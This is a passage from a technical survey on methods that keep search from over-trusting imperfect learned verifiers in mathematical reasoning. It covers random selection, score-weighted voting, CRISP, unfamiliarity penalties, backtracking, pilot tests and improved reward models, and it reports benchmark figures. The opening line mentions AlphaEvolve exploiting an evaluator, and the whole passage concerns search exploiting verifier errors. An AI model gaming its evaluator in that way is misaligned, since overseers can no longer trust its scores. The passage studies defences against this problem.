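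## Ways to limit how much search trusts the verifier

When AlphaEvolve exploited an evaluator, Georgiev and colleagues could rewrite the evaluator. Developers can't correct a learned verifier by editing a line of code, so they usually change how the search uses its scores. In formal domains, axiom audits and independent kernels can eliminate some kinds of false positive. The remedies below apply more widely, but most only make the search less likely to select a false positive.

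### Choosing candidates partly at random

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies on the OVM-guided beam search where they had traced the failures. This search keeps 8 of 64 candidates per round.

In *stochastic selection*, the search draws candidates at random instead of taking the top eight. A candidate with score s gets a weight of e^(s/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A candidate at 0.9 is about 150 times as likely to be drawn as one at 0.4 when T = 0.1, but only 1.05 times as likely when T = 10.

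The other remedy is a *one-time rollout*. The generator finishes each candidate once, and the OVM scores the finished solution. The search then ranks candidates by λ times this new score plus (1 − λ) times the candidate's original score.

The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the share of rounds in which the search kept a valid candidate. The generator was DeepSeekMath 7B.

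| Remedy | GSM8K | MATH | Unfamiliar Level 4 | Unfamiliar Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, T = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Stochastic, T = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Stochastic, T = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Rollout, λ = 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Rollout, λ = 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

On MATH and the unfamiliar Level 5 problems, the best setting came closest to ignoring the OVM. This is weaker evidence against the OVM than it seems, because the measure favours variety. A round counts as a success if at least one of the eight survivors is valid. If 20% of candidates are valid, eight random picks include a valid one 83% of the time, although fewer than two of the eight are valid on average.

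Yu and colleagues didn't report how either remedy changed the accuracy of the final answers. Stochastic selection helps keep correct candidates in the search, but false positives keep their high scores and can still be chosen as the final answer. It adds almost no computation and needs no labels, except perhaps to choose the temperature.

Rollouts take much more compute. For a ten-step solution, finishing all 64 candidates in every round raises the total from 640 generated steps to 3,520. The same OVM also scores the finished solutions, so the search can still favor a solution with a mistake if the OVM overrates it at the end.

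### Adding up scores by answer

In the score-weighted vote that Snell and colleagues used, an answer's total is the number of times it appears multiplied by its average score, so a rare false positive can't decide the result. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of solutions with an average score of 0.7, and one solution in 1,000 reaches a wrong answer with a score of 0.99. In 1,000 samples, the totals are about 210 and 1. Standard best-of-n, which picks the single highest-scoring solution, could easily return the wrong answer.

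The same property hurts accuracy on hard problems. If the correct answer appears in 2% of 1,000 samples with an average score of 0.9, and a common wrong answer appears in 30% with an average of 0.1, their total scores are 18 and 30. The wrong answer wins despite its much lower average score.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Broken Compass*, built a search method called CRISP around this kind of grouping. They had noticed that the highest-scored wrong answer to a question usually appeared fewer than five times among the samples, and took this as a sign that reward models misjudge rare answers. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, though, because on an easy question nearly all samples are correct, so every wrong answer is rare.

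CRISP works in rounds. The generator writes several complete solutions, and the method groups them by final answer and adds up the normalised scores in each group. If all the solutions reach the same answer, it stops. Otherwise, it takes opening steps from high-scoring solutions in the leading groups, and the generator writes new solutions that continue from them. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 in percent.

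| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, ORM | Qwen2.5-3B, PRM | Llama-3.1-8B, ORM | Llama-3.1-8B, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no verifier | 64 | 64 | 57 | 57 |
| Best-of-n | 65 | 61 | 47 | 62 |
| Score-weighted vote | 67 | 60 | 53 | 62 |
| CRISP | 70 | 76 | 49 | 67 |

With the PRM, the weighted vote did no better than best-of-n, so CRISP's gains there probably come mostly from reusing good openings. With Llama and the ORM, every method that used the scores did worse than a plain vote. CRISP also did worse than the weighted vote, perhaps because its later solutions continued from openings that the ORM had scored too highly.

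CRISP used about as many tokens per MATH question as best-of-n (11,500) and fewer than half as many as beam search (27,000). It took 91 seconds, compared with 59 for best-of-n, presumably because each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

Once there is a verifier, CRISP and the weighted vote need no labelled problems, but they do need final answers that a program can match, which rules out proofs and research hypotheses. Both methods stop rare false positives from being selected, but they favour a common mistake that the verifier overrates, because its high scores and its frequency both count towards it.

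### Penalising unfamiliar solutions

A reward model may be least reliable on solutions unlike those it was trained on, and a wider search finds more such solutions. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) therefore subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from each solution's score.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary solutions. The network predicts poorly on text unlike its training data, so its squared prediction error α can serve as the penalty. The adjusted score is

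$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - \lambda\alpha$$

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here is a made-up example with λ = 0.5.

| Solution | Score r | Unfamiliarity α | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, with an odd layout | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B: correct, with a standard method | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| C: correct, with an unusual method | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

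The penalty changes the winner from A to B, and any λ above about 0.27 is enough for B to beat A. But the penalty also pushes C, a correct solution, into last place. A wrong solution with a familiar mistake, a score of 2.0 and an unfamiliarity of 0.3 would have an adjusted score of 1.85 and beat all three.

Yu, Wu and Block tested the method on up to n = 512 solutions per problem, generated by Llama-3.2-3B and scored by the OASST reward model. They trained the penalty network only on solutions to GSM8K problems. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them outside mathematics. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

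| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K but did not eliminate it, although the paper describes accuracy there as rising monotonically. On the other two benchmarks, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most ordinary-looking solution. This is better evidence that the reward model was weak than that the combination was strong. The main comparison also omits majority voting, a natural alternative to that method.

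Some of the gain may come from penalizing formatting errors. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash marks. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong solution that left out the marks fell from first place among 1,000 to 996th after the penalty was applied. That solution also contained a real mistake, so the example doesn't show which of the two caused the drop.

The paper also proves that the penalty helps in a simplified model, where the reward model's errors depend only on features irrelevant to quality and the penalty detects those features. But ordinary best-of-n doesn't decline in that model either. It achieves a fixed fraction of the best available quality, about 71% if the irrelevant features affect the scores as much as the relevant ones. So the theorem supports the penalty but doesn't explain the declines in the experiments.

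Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model again. Training the penalty network requires problems but not their answers, though choosing the penalty weight λ well probably requires some labelled problems. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with λ = 0.2 and 81.0% with λ = 0.8.

The method could therefore work for open-ended questions, but it would penalise original answers, which the search is often meant to find. It can keep unfamiliar false positives from being selected, but it doesn't penalise familiar ones. The tests used reward models that score whole answers, so its effect on PRM-guided beam search is unknown.

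### Letting the search undo steps

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* uses an example to show how small scoring errors build up in a search that can't backtrack. The search builds a string from the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is correct. The verifier is perfect except that it slightly overrates strings that end in a.

Suppose a verifier scores strings built from two letters, a and b, and overrates each choice of *a* by 10%. A sampler that picks each letter with probability proportional to its score then picks *a* about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 100 letters, a string of all *a*'s is about 105 times as likely as it should be. Every string is still correct, so this only reduces variety, but in a mathematics problem the overrated option could be a poor method.

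The proposed remedy, *VGB*, is a random walk that can remove steps from a partial solution as well as add them. The weight for removing the last step is the current partial solution's score. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability of writing it times the score of the result. If the current score is 0.6 and the scores of the possible continuations average 0.2, weighted by the generator's probabilities, the walk removes the last step with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

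Backtracking is useful when a verifier recognises a mistake one step late. For example, a solution might take 20 steps, with half of the possible next steps always being dead ends and a verifier that can't recognise a dead end until the search has moved one step past it. An exact check tests the finished solution. A search that only moves forward has to guess 19 steps correctly, which happens about once in 500,000 attempts. VGB backs out of each dead end and reaches a correct solution after about 780 moves on average.

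VGB's main guarantee requires an exact final check and a limit on the verifier's error at every step. Each score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, which here is the chance that the generator will reach a correct solution from that point. VGB then produces correct solutions in almost the same proportions as the generator would, however long they are. The number of moves in one walk grows roughly as

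$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

where H is the number of steps in a solution. A walk may also end on an unfinished solution and need a restart, which can raise the total to about H³.

This guarantee doesn't cover the 20-step example, because the dead ends there have no chance of success but get positive scores. It also offers little protection against confident false positives. If a step with a 0.1% chance of success gets a score of 0.9, the score is 900 times the true chance, and the bound on the number of moves grows by a factor of more than 600 billion.

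A second theorem assumes a limit only on the average error, measured on the partial solutions that lead to correct answers, and doesn't need an exact final check. Its guarantee is weaker, because most correct solutions stay reasonably likely to appear but something still has to pick them out from the wrong ones. The bound on the number of moves also rises to about H⁵.

Ordinary PRM training doesn't ensure either condition. Training on rollouts typically minimises squared error on the generator's usual solutions. If a step has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the PRM scores it zero, the squared error is negligible, but the search may lose its only route to the answer. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the PRM is only known to have either a small absolute error or a small average error on the generator's usual solutions.

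Even with a perfect verifier, VGB backtracks about half the time, because the continuations then have the same average score as the current partial solution. For H = 20 steps, H² is 400 and H³ is 8,000, while a search that never backtracks makes 20 moves.

The experiments tested VGB on balanced brackets, Python test cases, sentences without the letter "e" and two artificial tasks. On the Python task, the distribution of test-case lengths was about 24% closer to the target with VGB than with a forward-only sampler, but two other measures showed no clear difference. None of the experiments used standard mathematics benchmarks.

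Backtracking needs no labelled problems beyond those used to train the verifier. It can correct an intermediate false positive if later scores expose it, but not a finished solution that the final check wrongly accepts. Open-ended questions usually have no exact final check, so only the weaker guarantee could apply to them.

### Testing a small search before a large one

Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing beam widths 1 and 2 on a small set of labelled problems and widening the search only if width 2 is better. Their results fit this rule, since the PRM helped at width 2 and more at width 4, while perplexity gave practically no gain at either. But the rule doesn't determine the exact width, since Mistral with the PRM did worse at width 3 than at width 2.

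A search can also do well in a small pilot and fail when scaled up. The three-band verifier described earlier improves at first and declines only with larger pools, so a test with two samples would have missed the decline. For best-of-n, scoring one large pool per problem is enough to plot Gui and colleagues' curve for every smaller n. Beam search needs a separate run for each width.

A small pilot may also have too few problems to detect the gain reliably. Width 2 improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.1 points. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong when the width changes, a pilot needs about 900 problems for a gain of that size to be twice its standard error. For Mistral's gain of 8.5 points, about 110 problems would be enough even if 20% of answers switched.

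For domains without labels, Dalal and colleagues suggest treating narrow margins between the top two scores as a warning. This is a much weaker test, because a verifier can score a wrong candidate far above the rest. Margins also shrink as the pool grows, even with the same verifier. With Gaussian scores, the average gap between the top two is 0.73 standard deviations among 4 candidates and 0.48 among 16. Dalal and colleagues reported margins only for perplexity in one subject, so it isn't clear that a better scorer would have larger ones.

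They also propose subtracting the expected selection bonus from the winning score, but have not tested this. The correction could help to compare winners from pools of different sizes, or to decide whether any candidate is good enough to accept. It would not change which candidate wins within a pool if the same amount were subtracted from every score.

All these tests only help a developer decide when to stop. The false positives remain, and a later, wider search could still select them.

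### A better verifier or more samples

A better verifier can help more than a much larger search. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) changes how a PRM learns from the Math-Shepherd data. At each step, the PRM estimates h, the chance that the reasoning goes wrong there if it has been right so far. Multiplying the values of 1 − h across the steps so far gives the chance that the reasoning is still right. Training pushes the final product towards 1 for solutions with right answers and towards 0 for those with wrong ones.

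The table compares it with an ordinary PRM trained on the same data. The entries are percent accuracy on MATH-500 with beam search, and the column headings give the number of samples.

| Generator | Ordinary PRM, 8 | Ordinary PRM, 100 | New PRM, 8 | New PRM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 55.7 | 58.0 | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.7 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |

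With all three generators, the new PRM was slightly more accurate with 8 samples than the ordinary PRM with 100. One exception was a set of Chinese college-entrance problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.8% with the new PRM and 8 samples, against 43.8% with the ordinary PRM and 100.

The new PRM still makes errors that search can exploit. With Llama, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 42.1% with 20 samples and fell to 41.0% with 100. In a best-of-128 test with Qwen2.5-3B, the new PRM chose a correct solution for 56.6% of problems, compared with 54.6% for the ordinary PRM, although 90.2% of problems had at least one correct solution among the samples. A solution's score also can't recover after a mistake, because multiplying it by further probabilities never raises it, which is a disadvantage with reasoning models that correct themselves.

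A better verifier can remove false positives rather than just delay their selection, but training this one required labelled steps. The Math-Shepherd labels depend on an answer key, so the same approach can't be used for open-ended questions.

Developers can also put resources into improving the generator. Li and colleagues compared CRISP on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The retrained model scored 88% on MATH-500, against 79% for CRISP, but only 65% on commonsense questions, against 72%. The reported lengths on MATH-500, about 9,600 tokens for the retrained model and 1,000 for CRISP, suggest that CRISP uses far less compute. However, a separate comparison in the paper gives CRISP about 11,500 tokens per MATH question, so the smaller figure probably counts only one of its solutions.

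For open-ended questions, the extra money may be better spent on laboratory experiments. If each of the top five hypotheses independently has a 20% chance of being right, testing all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one that works. The judge then only has to place a good hypothesis in the top five, and the experiments provide the final check.
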